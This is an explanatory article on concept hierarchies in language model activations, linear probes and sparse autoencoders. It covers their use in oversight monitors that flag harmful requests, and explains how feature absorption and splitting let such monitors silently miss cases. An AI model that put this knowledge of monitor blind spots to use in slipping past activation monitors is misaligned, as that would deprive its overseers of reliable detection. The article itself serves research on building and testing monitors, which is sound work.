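# Concept hierarchies in language model representations and their use for oversight

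## What a concept hierarchy in a language model would be

A concept hierarchy orders concepts from general to specific. Crime is more general than fraud, and fraud is more general than phishing, in which a criminal sends messages that pose as a bank or an employer to steal passwords or money. People create these hierarchies by hand for dictionaries, libraries and police statistics. Developers don't build one into a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. But the model has to handle both general and specific concepts, and there is some evidence that its internal representations of them are related in a regular way. This could be useful to developers who want to detect harmful uses of a model by reading its internal state. A detector that connects fraud with phishing might catch cases that a detector with a list of unconnected concepts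 misses.

### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) worked with four models whose activations each contain roughly 3,000 to 5,000 numbers.

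A single entry rarely has a clear meaning, since it tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers have found directions easier to interpret. If we picture the activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction is a particular mixture of the entries, and the point's distance along it works as a score. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation lies far along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak, and perhaps along one for the Matterhorn itself. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, often as such a direction. The example includes both a general feature (peak) and a specific one (Matterhorn), but it doesn't show how their directions relate.

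The idea that models encode information this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one version: if an input involves concepts with vectors $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the activation is their sum, $h = c_1 + \dots + c_n$. Researchers dispute how far this holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate the strong claim that all features are directions from the weak claim that some are. Counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, count against the strong claim. The weak claim is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that the failed feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name one feature, one model, one layer and one set of texts. Claims about hierarchies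 need similar detail, because "the model has a concept hierarchy" is too vague to test without saying which concepts, and where.

The standard test for a single feature is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations. The probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the feature as present if the total exceeds a threshold. A probe can fail even when the activations contain the relevant information, because the model may represent it under a different concept from the one researchers tested. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment with a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes for whether it held "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99%.

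A positive result shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation and watch the output. Sakata and colleagues, for instance, took the activation for "Paris", subtracted a vector for "part of France", added one for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model now gave Germany as the country.

### Sparse autoencoders

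A probe can only find a concept that somebody has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a longer list $z$ in which nearly all entries are zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and each latent has its own direction in the decoder. The rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ is a constant vector $b$ plus the directions of the active latents (the columns of a matrix $D$), each multiplied by the latent's strength. In the basic version, training minimises

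$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1, \qquad \hat{h} = b + Dz.$$

The squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes activity by adding up the strengths of the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Many recent designs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ strongest latents for each token. Either way, the usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one token. For example, an autoencoder with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40 uses an average of 40 latents per token and leaves the rest at zero. A lower L0 means a sparser code and usually a worse reconstruction. *SAEBench* (2025) observes that most improvements to the method have aimed at a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

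The reasoning behind sparsity is that a whole library covers countless concepts, but any one sentence involves only a few. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as examples of what early latents tracked. Researchers label a latent by looking at the tokens on which it is most active, often using another language model to propose the wording. The label remains a guess. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, classes a label that rests only on selected examples as weak evidence and calls for tests on near misses, which would expose a wrong label. The training formula rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents, but it has no term for meaning or for the relations between latents.

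### Parents, children and the shape of a hierarchy

One concept is the parent of another if every instance of the child is also an instance of the parent. Fraud is a parent of phishing, for example, because every phishing message is a fraud, though many frauds involve no phishing. For latents, the corresponding test is activation coverage, which is the share of tokens activating the child latent that also activate the parent. A perfect parent would score 100%. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, add other criteria, including that the child be more specific in meaning and that a parent's children resemble one another.

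The simplest shape for a hierarchy is a tree, in which every concept except the topmost has exactly one parent. Phishing does not fit in a tree because it has two parents. It is a kind of fraud, because it deceives people for gain, and a kind of computer crime, because it works through email and fake websites.

Compilers of crime statistics face this problem. The international classification of crimes that the United Nations endorsed in 2015 (ICCS) has mutually exclusive categories. It includes codes for acts against computer systems, such as hacking, but online fraud is a traditional crime that involves a computer. *Measuring cybercrime through the ICCS lens* (2023), a brief from the UN's crime office, UNODC, explains that such offences have no cybercrime code of their own, so statisticians must attach a separate "cybercrime-related" tag to each record for it to count in the cybercrime figures.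 The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) recommends a similar approach for American police data, in which each record has a base offence plus a flag. *Understanding cybercrime*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, instead lists phishing under "combination offences", in a different branch from fraud.

In a directed acyclic graph, a concept can have several parents, so phishing can fall under both fraud and computer crime. Links run from parent to child, and no chain of links leads back to the concept where it started.

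A lattice also requires any two concepts to have a most specific shared generalisation and a most general shared specialisation. Suppose the graph also contains fake web shops, which take payment and send nothing, and which, like phishing, stand directly under both fraud and computer crime. Phishing and fake web shops then share two generalisations, neither more specific than the other, so the graph is not a lattice. Adding the concept of computer fraud, below fraud and computer crime and above phishing and fake web shops, fixes this. Computer fraud is the most specific concept that covers both schemes and the most general one that falls under both fraud and computer crime. If two concepts never overlap, their shared specialisation is an empty concept at the bottom of the lattice, with no instances. A lattice therefore has a place for the combination of fraud and computer crime even if nobody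 has named it. Formal concept analysis, a mathematical method that builds lattices from tables of objects and their attributes, finds such places automatically.

Researchers who want a human hierarchy to compare with a model's usually use WordNet, a database of English that Princeton University first released in 1985. It groups synonyms into sets, one per concept, and links each set to more general ones. These links are transitive. A cockatoo is a parrot and a parrot is a bird, so a cockatoo is a bird. Koeva and Hristov (2023), in *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, counted 82,114 noun concepts in version 3.0, of which 1,421, less than 2%, have more than one direct parent. A spoon is both cutlery and a container. Such cases make WordNet a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree, as *The Topology of WordNet* (2003) points out, though its noun hierarchy is close to a tree.

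Koeva and Hristov regard the additional parents as a defect. In their view, only one parent identifies what the thing is, and the others express a different relation, such as its function or origin. One could object on the same grounds to placing phishing under both "fraud" and "computer crime", since "fraud" describes the act and "computer crime" describes how it is committed. The objection matters little for detection, because phishing is both fraud and computer crime, so evidence of phishing is evidence of both.

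Comparing a model's hierarchy with WordNet shows how closely it agrees with people, but a model may group things differently without being wrong. Grandien and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found swimming pools and billiards under the same parent, probably because English uses "pool" for both.

### Monitors, recall and false alarms

Oversight here means that a monitor reads a model's internal features while the model is in use and flags harmful behaviour, so that the developer can block a reply or investigate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such monitors at Google DeepMind. These probes read the activations of a Gemini model and flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed the monitors that Google now runs on Gemini for its users. Probes are attractive because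 they add almost no computation, since the model already computes the activations they read. The best probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have another language model read every request.

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a monitor flags 80 of those and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 2%. Only 80 of the 278 flagged requests, or 29%, are harmful, because harmless requests are so much more common. If the developer lowers the threshold, the monitor might flag 90 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones. This raises recall to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 5%, but it doesn't make the monitor any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

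A comparison between monitors therefore means little unless both have the same false-alarm rate. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared monitors across 15 models, setting each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Monitors that read the activation just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the choice of harmless inputs. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold that suited one dataset did not suit another.

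The simplest monitor built on an autoencoder would track a flat list of latents, with no record of how they relate. A hierarchy-aware monitor would combine evidence from latents for related general and specific concepts, so that a weak sign of fraud and a weak sign of phishing could together raise an alarm.

### Three questions that need separate answers

There are three separate questions about a concept hierarchy in a language model. The first is whether the model's activations contain one. The second is whether the features that researchers extract from those activations, mainly the latents of sparse autoencoders, show it. The third is whether a monitor that uses the hierarchy catches more harm at the same false-alarm rate. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next.

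Sakata and colleagues found direct evidence of hierarchy in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. A linear method identified a concept's parent in 52% of cases for research topics and 93% for organisations, with other subjects in between. They tested only relations that the model could already state correctly, and their data gave every concept a single parent, so the result supports tree structures but does not address concepts with several parents, such as phishing. The method also used labelled pairs of parents and children, which an autoencoder does not have.

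Sparsity can even keep an autoencoder's parent latent from activating when its child does. When a text concerns phishing, activating both a fraud latent and a phishing latent uses two of the few latents that can be active at once. Training can save one by letting the phishing latent carry the fraud direction as well. The fraud latent then stays inactive on phishing texts, even though it ought to cover them. This effect is called absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) illustrates it with spelling, where the parent is "starts with s" and the child is "starts with st". In autoencoders with an L0 of 40, the parent latent was active 41% of the time when the child latent was. In less sparse autoencoders, with an L0 of 160, the figure was 91%.

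The coverage test can also accept false parents. A latent that is active on almost every token would pass as a parent of nearly anything, and *Tree SAE* (2026) presents evidence that two latents can pass the test while having unrelated meanings. Lamsiyah and colleagues also review experiments in which autoencoders trained on randomised models had, in several settings, interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on properly trained models. A tidy arrangement of latents may therefore reflect the text or the method rather than anything the model has learned.

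Even if the latents form a sound hierarchy, a monitor might gain nothing from it. The activation reconstructed from the latents cannot hold more information about the input than the original does, which Peng and colleagues offer as one reason why classifiers on latents did not beat classifiers on raw activations across 113 detection tasks. A monitor that uses the hierarchy therefore has to outperform an ordinary linear probe as well as a flat feature list. Parent latents can also cause false alarms. A fraud latent is likely to be active on a bank's advice to its customers about fraud, so a monitor that gives it more weight will flag more such pages. Better detection would not show that the model itself relates the concepts as the hierarchy does, because combining several noisy signals can help either way.

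## How parent and child concepts are placed in activation space

The last layer of a language model is the easiest place to look for a concept hierarchy, because a single known formula turns the activation there into the next word. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) used this formula to show that the vector for a specific concept such as "mammal" should equal the vector for a general one such as "animal" plus a part at right angles to the animal vector. They found roughly this arrangement in two models, and later researchers have argued over how much of it reflects meaning.

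### From the output formula to right angles

Besides computing activations, a model stores one vector for every token in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector. Write $\lambda(x)$ for the final activation after a text $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ for the unembedding vector of a token $y$. The model scores $y$ as a possible next token by the dot product $\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

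$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y'))}.$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If one token's score rises by 1 relative to another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

The formula does not settle which vectors are at right angles. We can stretch the unembedding vectors in any direction, and as long as we shrink the activations to match, every probability stays the same. In symbols, we can replace the two vectors by

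$$g(y) = A(\gamma(y) - \gamma_0), \qquad \ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$$

for any invertible matrix $A$ and any constant vector $\gamma_0$. The angles do change, so a claim about right angles needs a rule for choosing $A$. Park and colleagues use a causal inner product. This is a choice of $A$ that puts two concepts at right angles whenever they can vary independently, as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes can. They estimate $A$ by whitening, which shifts and rescales the unembedding vectors until the cloud of all tokens has the same spread in every direction.

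One approach treats a concept as a set of tokens. "Dog" and "tiger" belong to the set for mammal, and mammal is a child of animal because its set lies inside the animal set. A vector represents "animal" if adding it to the activation makes animal words more likely without changing independent concepts, such as the language of the text, or the relative probabilities of different animal words. If it made "dog" more likely relative to "robin", it would be a mixture of animal and mammal.

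This requirement has a strong consequence. Every animal token must have the same dot product with the animal vector, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog", and with a suitable $\gamma_0$ every other token has a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues do not expect training to produce this exactly, only scores that cluster tightly around the two values. (A looser account, in which a concept covers everything on one side of a threshold, drops the requirement.)

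The equal scores also give each concept a length. A direction alone has none, since any multiple of it points the same way. Park and colleagues set the length of the animal vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ so that $\ell_{\text{animal}}^\top g(y) = \|\ell_{\text{animal}}\|^2$ for every animal token $y$. Geometrically, every animal token then projects onto the tip of the animal vector. With lengths fixed, it makes sense to subtract a parent from a child, and their main theorem concerns this difference:

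$$\ell_{\text{parent}} \perp (\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}}).$$

The proof starts from the fact that adding $\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}$ to an activation raises the scores of mammals relative to other animals and leaves the scores of non-animals unchanged. This difference vector therefore represents a distinction among animals. The animal vector must not affect that distinction, so the two vectors are perpendicular under the causal inner product. For the same reason, the difference between two siblings, such as mammal and bird, is perpendicular to the parent. Successive steps down a chain, such as animal to mammal and mammal to dog, are also perpendicular to each other.

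### An example in three dimensions

Suppose the animal vector is $(2, 0, 0)$, the mammal vector is $(2, 1, 0)$ and the bird vector is $(2, 0, 1)$. Mammal minus animal is $(0, 1, 0)$, whose dot product with the animal vector is zero, as the theorem requires. The mammal vector itself is only about 27 degrees from the animal vector. Three tokens that fit these concepts exactly would have the following positions and dot products.

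| Token | Position | With animal | With mammal | With bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, −4) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| robin | (2, −4, 1) | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| oak | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector to the activation raises the scores of "dog" and "robin" by 4 each and leaves the score of "oak" unchanged. The odds of "dog" against "oak" therefore grow about 55-fold, while the odds of "dog" against "robin" stay the same. Adding $(0, 1, 0)$ instead raises the score of "dog" by 1, lowers that of "robin" by 4 and leaves that of "oak" unchanged.

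The vectors for mammal and bird both contain the whole animal vector, so they are only 37 degrees apart. Park and colleagues point out that this could be a problem for sparse autoencoders, since latents for animal, mammal and bird would have nearly parallel directions that are hard to tell apart. They suggest using latents for animal, mammal minus animal, and bird minus animal instead, and some later autoencoders are built on a similar idea.

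The theorem does not require the hierarchy to be a tree. If phishing is both a type of fraud and a type of computer crime, its vector must project fully onto the vectors of both parents. The geometry therefore allows a concept to have several parents, although the experiments used only one parent for each concept.

Park and colleagues represent a category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a polytope (a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a cube) whose corners are the vectors of the values. If the model can give the values any probabilities, the polytope must be a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. The vectors for three values cannot lie on one line, because moving along the line could not raise the probability of one value without changing the odds between the other two.

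### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet and assigned each one all the words below it, so "dog" counts for both mammal and animal. They kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small Google model with 256,000 tokens and activations of 2,048 numbers. They estimated each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the concept's words have similar values and are separated from other words. Results for a second model, LLaMA-3-8B, were largely the same.

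The researchers tested whether a concept's vector carries over to new words. They estimated each vector from 70% of the concept's words and projected the other 30% onto it, scaled so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. Held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors, giving each word the vector of another, the average for held-out members fell to about 0. Words for mammals therefore share something that an arbitrary list of words does not.

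Related concepts also had similar vectors. After shuffling, parent and child vectors were still similar because their word lists overlap, but sibling vectors no longer were.

The researchers also tested the effect on the output. Adding the contrast between animal and plant changed the score difference between animal and plant words by 5.1 on average, and the difference between reptile and mammal words by −0.06. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the change depends only on the stored vectors and not on the text. The test is therefore a calculation on the same word lists that produced the concept vectors. The changes in the reptile-mammal difference also had a standard deviation of 1.2, so many individual pairs did shift, some by a factor of three or more in their odds.

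To test the theorem itself, the researchers measured the cosine between the parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. The cosines were close to 0, meaning nearly a right angle, but far from 0 when the researchers replaced the parent with a random concept. However, the random parent is a poor control. Subtracting an unrelated vector makes the difference point partly away from that vector, so even two random vectors of equal length would give a cosine of about −0.7.

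The shuffled vectors are a better control, but at first they also gave right angles, because the child's words are a subset of the parent's. Suppose six words have vectors of length 1 that are all perpendicular to each other, the parent is the average of all six, and the child is the average of three of them. The parent's dot product with itself is $6 \times \frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{6}$, and its dot product with the child is $3 \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{6}$. These are equal, so child minus parent is perpendicular to the parent. The same is true even if the parent's words are unrelated, as in Park and colleagues' example of "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

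They therefore repeated the test with a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines stayed near 0 with the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 with the shuffled ones. This is a large shift, since chance alone produces cosines of about 0.02 in 2,048 dimensions. The real animal vector still fits a mammal word left out of the animal sample, because that word resembles the animal words that remain.

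### Right angles from random concepts

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that right angles and polytopes appear in high-dimensional spaces whether or not the concepts mean anything. They ran the original code on new word lists, including one of emotion words grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, and one of five nonsense categories with about a hundred unrelated objects each. Both lists produced much the same right angles as the animals had, and the nonsense categories also formed a simplex. Real animal categories still formed a simplex after the researchers replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones.

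Part of their explanation is whitening, which pushes the token vectors towards right angles. In a space with at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make the vectors all exactly perpendicular, and the calculation with six words would then hold for any made-up nested lists. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular, but random vectors in a high-dimensional space come close. The cosine between two of them is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions, which gives the figure of 0.02 for Gemma.

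Three random points almost never fall on one line, and four almost never fall in one plane. Similarly, a handful of random vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form a simplex, so we can't learn anything about the model from finding one for mammal, bird and fish.

Golechha and colleagues also argue that the vectors for joy and sadness should point in opposite directions, since the two are opposites, but look unrelated after whitening. This argument is less convincing because joy and sadness are also siblings under "emotion", and on the account they criticise, siblings share their parent's vector.

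Given this objection, the polytopes and the right angles that Park and colleagues found using complete word lists no longer count as evidence. The objection does not affect the theorem, which covers only what follows if suitable vectors exist. It also does not explain the results for held-out words, the similarity of siblings or the test with separate 70% samples. Shuffling preserves the dimensions, the whitening and the overall cloud of vectors but weakens or removes all three results, so they must depend on which word has which vector.

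Even in the results that survive, the right angles depend on how they are measured as well as on the model. This is a weakness, because the choice of measurement has no effect on the model's outputs. Park and colleagues report that the right angles disappear if they centre the vectors without whitening them.

### A hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that related words' tendency to appear near each other in text is enough to produce a hierarchical geometry. This is a simpler explanation for why mammal words share a component than another possibility, that the model may need one to handle mammals as a class.

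Their theory concerns word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a single vector based on the words around it. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ appear close together. The relevant quantity is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

which is zero if two words appear together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do so more often. The word vectors follow from the main eigenvectors of the matrix $M$. An eigenvector here is a pattern that assigns a number to each word, and its eigenvalue measures how much the word vectors vary along that pattern.

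Nava and Wyart assume that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the number of WordNet links between the two words, and that it falls as this number grows. On English Wikipedia, the average $M_{ij}$ fell roughly exponentially with the number of links $d$, and their fitted curve is $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$. Their example is a tree of seven words, with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal".

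One pattern assigns +1 to "bird", −1 to "fish" and 0 to the rest. Every other word is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so their contributions to that word cancel. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue $f(0) - f(2)$, or about 1.8. The contrast between "flower" and "tree" has the same eigenvalue. The pattern that gives the three plant words one sign and the three animal words the other has a larger eigenvalue, about 2.7, because the contributions from words on the same side add up. Only a pattern with the same sign for every word has a larger one, about 3.5. The main axes of the word vectors thus separate plants from animals first and birds from fish later. Nava and Wyart prove that this coarse-to-fine order holds for symmetric trees of any depth.

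The theory was tested on real vectors using 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting concept. The predicted axes matched the actual ones much better than they did for shuffled words, both in word2vec and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. The match also held without whitening, so this form of the hierarchy does not depend on the choice of $A$.

They then built artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone and ran Park and colleagues' 70% test on them. The differences between child and parent were nearly perpendicular to the parent, much as in Gemma, but they were not exactly perpendicular even without noise. The test therefore cannot rule out co-occurrence as the explanation, although it had ruled out nested word lists.

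This criticism differs from that of Golechha and colleagues. Nava and Wyart accept that the hierarchy in the vectors is real and reflects how people write about plants and animals, but they dispute that the model must have a special mechanism for it. Their proofs cover word2vec but not language model training. They also left out ambiguous words and gave every word a single parent, so their theory does not predict where a concept like phishing would be placed.

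### Middle layers and longer names

An unembedding vector belongs to one token and is the same in every context, whereas activations in the middle layers depend on context and can represent names that take several tokens. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared these activations across 23 models. The arrangement of words was similar across the models, and this similarity was well above the levels found with word2vec and a similar method, GloVe. Scrambling the contexts reduced it. Pairwise co-occurrence therefore does not fully explain the arrangement in these layers, although richer statistics of text might.

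One result from Hu and colleagues complicates the idea that each concept has a fixed vector. They measured how a word's activation changes when a neutral prompt is replaced with one about, for example, the word's category. Different words moved in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. They did not test hierarchies, but the result means that a difference such as mammal minus animal may change from one context to the next.

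The most direct test of hierarchy in the middle layers is that of Sakata and colleagues, who call their method Linear Hierarchical Encoding. It covers names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", whose parent is "baseball player". In Llama 3.1 8B, they take the child's activation at layer 12 and the parent's at layer 21. Between the two layers the model does a complicated computation, which they approximate by a linear map,

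$$R(s) = Ws + b,$$

where $s$ is the child's activation. The matrix $W$ records how small changes in the child's activation affect the parent's, averaged over eight examples. Each level of the hierarchy has its own map. Running the map backwards turns a parent's activation into a vector at the child's layer, and the method assigns each new child to the parent whose vector has the largest dot product with the child's activation.

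Because the vector comes from the parent's own activation, the method also works for parents outside the training examples. Sakata and colleagues could therefore test it on whole branches held out of training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They compared the method with averaging the activations of each parent's children, and with a standard linear classifier, which had the advantage of access to some of the test data. They also made edits like the one that moved Paris from France to Germany, and counted an edit as a success if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

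| Subject | Correct parent: linear map | Correct parent: classifier | Correct parent: averaging | Successful edits: linear map | Successful edits: classifier | Successful edits: averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 55% | 41% | 67% | 58% | 42% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% | 29% | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| Persons | 89% | 63% | 47% | 65% | 32% | 10% |
| Organisations | 93% | 72% | 35% | 57% | 35% | 7% |
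| Organisms | 72% | 55% | 44% | 57% | 28% | 18% |

The linear map did best throughout. For example, after one edit the model classed the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, though a similar edit failed to make it class LeBron James as a tennis player. These edits are stronger evidence than the calculation on Gemma's output vectors, because the rest of the model processes the altered activation before producing an answer.

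However, the method can identify a concept's parent even when its edits fail to change the model's answer. On examples common to all four models, it identified the parents of organisms 80% of the time in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, but only 12% of the edits worked. In Llama 3.2 3B, it identified the parents 90% of the time, and 65% of the edits worked. A map trained on one subject and applied to another often still found the right parents, but far fewer edits succeeded, and for some pairs of subjects almost none did.

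Sakata and colleagues conclude that each subject has its own subspace for hierarchy, with about 150 to 250 dimensions, and that these subspaces have similar internal shapes. They compared the shapes with a method that tracks how clusters and loops form as it links points that are farther and farther apart. The average distance between the shapes of two subjects was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a subject and an ordinary collection of nouns. But the subject points were parent vectors already transformed by the linear map, while the noun points were raw activations, so the map may account for some of the gap.

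The method also provides little evidence about nesting, because it predicts each level separately and its predictions can contradict each other. It placed Leping, a Chinese city, in India but also in Eastern Asia, and it correctly classed the dolphin as a cetacean but put it among the fish. Sakata and colleagues did not test for right angles between parents and children, so their results neither confirm nor refute Park and colleagues' geometry in the middle layers.

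### Clusters are not hierarchies

Related concepts can also form groups without any being the parent of another. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) examined an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and grouped latents that tended to be active in the same stretches of 256 tokens. When the latents were split into two groups, one covered mainly code and mathematics and the other mainly English prose. Latents in the same group also tended to have similar directions, far more often than expected by chance.

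This is good evidence of organisation by topic, but the co-occurrence measures are symmetric and the parent-child relation is not. Suppose a fraud latent is active in 1,000 stretches of text and a phishing latent in 100 of those. One measure Li and colleagues tried divides the number of stretches in which both latents are active by the number in which at least one is, which gives 10% here. Two latents that are each active in 550 stretches and share 100 also score 10%, though neither contains the other. Activation coverage distinguishes the two pairs. It is 100% from phishing to fraud, because fraud is active wherever phishing is, and about 18% in either direction for the second pair. Stretches of 256 tokens are also too coarse to test for parents, since two latents can share a stretch without ever being active on the same token.

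### What the geometry can show

Word2vec consists of a list of vectors and does no reasoning with them, such as inferring that a bird is an animal. Its vectors still separate plants from animals and then birds from fish, so finding the same arrangement in a language model does not show that the model uses it. The model could use it even if the arrangement came from co-occurrence statistics, because a model can rely on patterns learned that way to predict text.

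The edits by Sakata and colleagues go further, but their prompts asked for the parent concept, so the edits don't show whether a model relies on the parent when the prompt doesn't ask about it. One could test this, for example, by removing the fraud component from an activation about phishing and checking whether the model still treats the request as fraud.

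## How sparse autoencoders split and absorb features

A sparse autoencoder can hide a hierarchy that the model's activations contain. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder sometimes replaces a general latent with several specific ones. In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. Splitting is often harmless, but absorption is a more serious problem for a monitor because the general latent still seems to work.

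### Feature splitting

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a latent for mathematics that splits into separate latents for algebra and geometry. They found a real case in Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One autoencoder with about 16,000 latents had separate latents for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", instead of a single latent for both.

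If we know about both latents, a rule that checks whether either is active covers about the same tokens as a general latent would. Similarly, if a fraud latent splits into latents for phishing, fake web shops and investment scams, a list with all three still covers those frauds. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, and leaves none for punctuation in general. If a monitor's list omits one of these latents, there is no general latent to cover the gap.

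Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with a sparse probe, a linear probe limited to the $k$ most useful latents. They score the probe by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged tokens that have the feature. If adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of a split. The second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 for the letter L, while for N, which had not split, each additional latent raised it by less than 0.01. Splitting was more common in autoencoders with a lower L0.

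Similar latents need not be children of a broader concept, however. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports experiments on artificial data arranged in a circle, a sphere and a helix. Standard autoencoders covered each shape with many latents, each for a small region. The points on a circle are neighbours, and none is a more general version of another. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, an autoencoder could therefore divide this one continuous feature among several latents that look like a split category.

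### Why training silences the parent

Absorption follows from how the training formula counts active latents. Let $p$ be the direction for fraud and $c$ the direction for what phishing adds to fraud, like "mammal minus animal" in the earlier example. Suppose $p$ and $c$ have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation is then $p$ for ordinary fraud and $p + c$ for phishing.

An autoencoder could use one latent with direction $p$ and another with direction $c$. On phishing, both would be active with strength 1, reconstructing the activation exactly with a sparsity penalty of 2.

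Alternatively, the second latent could point along the sum $p + c$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Autoencoders usually keep their decoder directions at length 1, so the latent's direction would be $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, and it would need a strength of 1.41 to reconstruct the phishing activation by itself. The reconstruction is just as good, but the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. Training therefore favours this solution, in which the fraud latent is inactive on phishing. Autoencoders that keep only the $K$ strongest latents have no such penalty, but they also benefit from using one latent instead of two.

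The fraud latent can stay inactive on phishing, even though the phishing activation $p + c$ contains $p$, because a latent's encoder direction determines when it is active and can differ from its decoder direction. With $p - c$ as its encoder direction, the fraud latent has strength $(p - c) \cdot p = 1$ on ordinary fraud and $(p - c) \cdot (p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0$ on phishing. Its decoder direction is still exactly $p$, so a researcher who inspected only the decoder would not see that the latent misses phishing.

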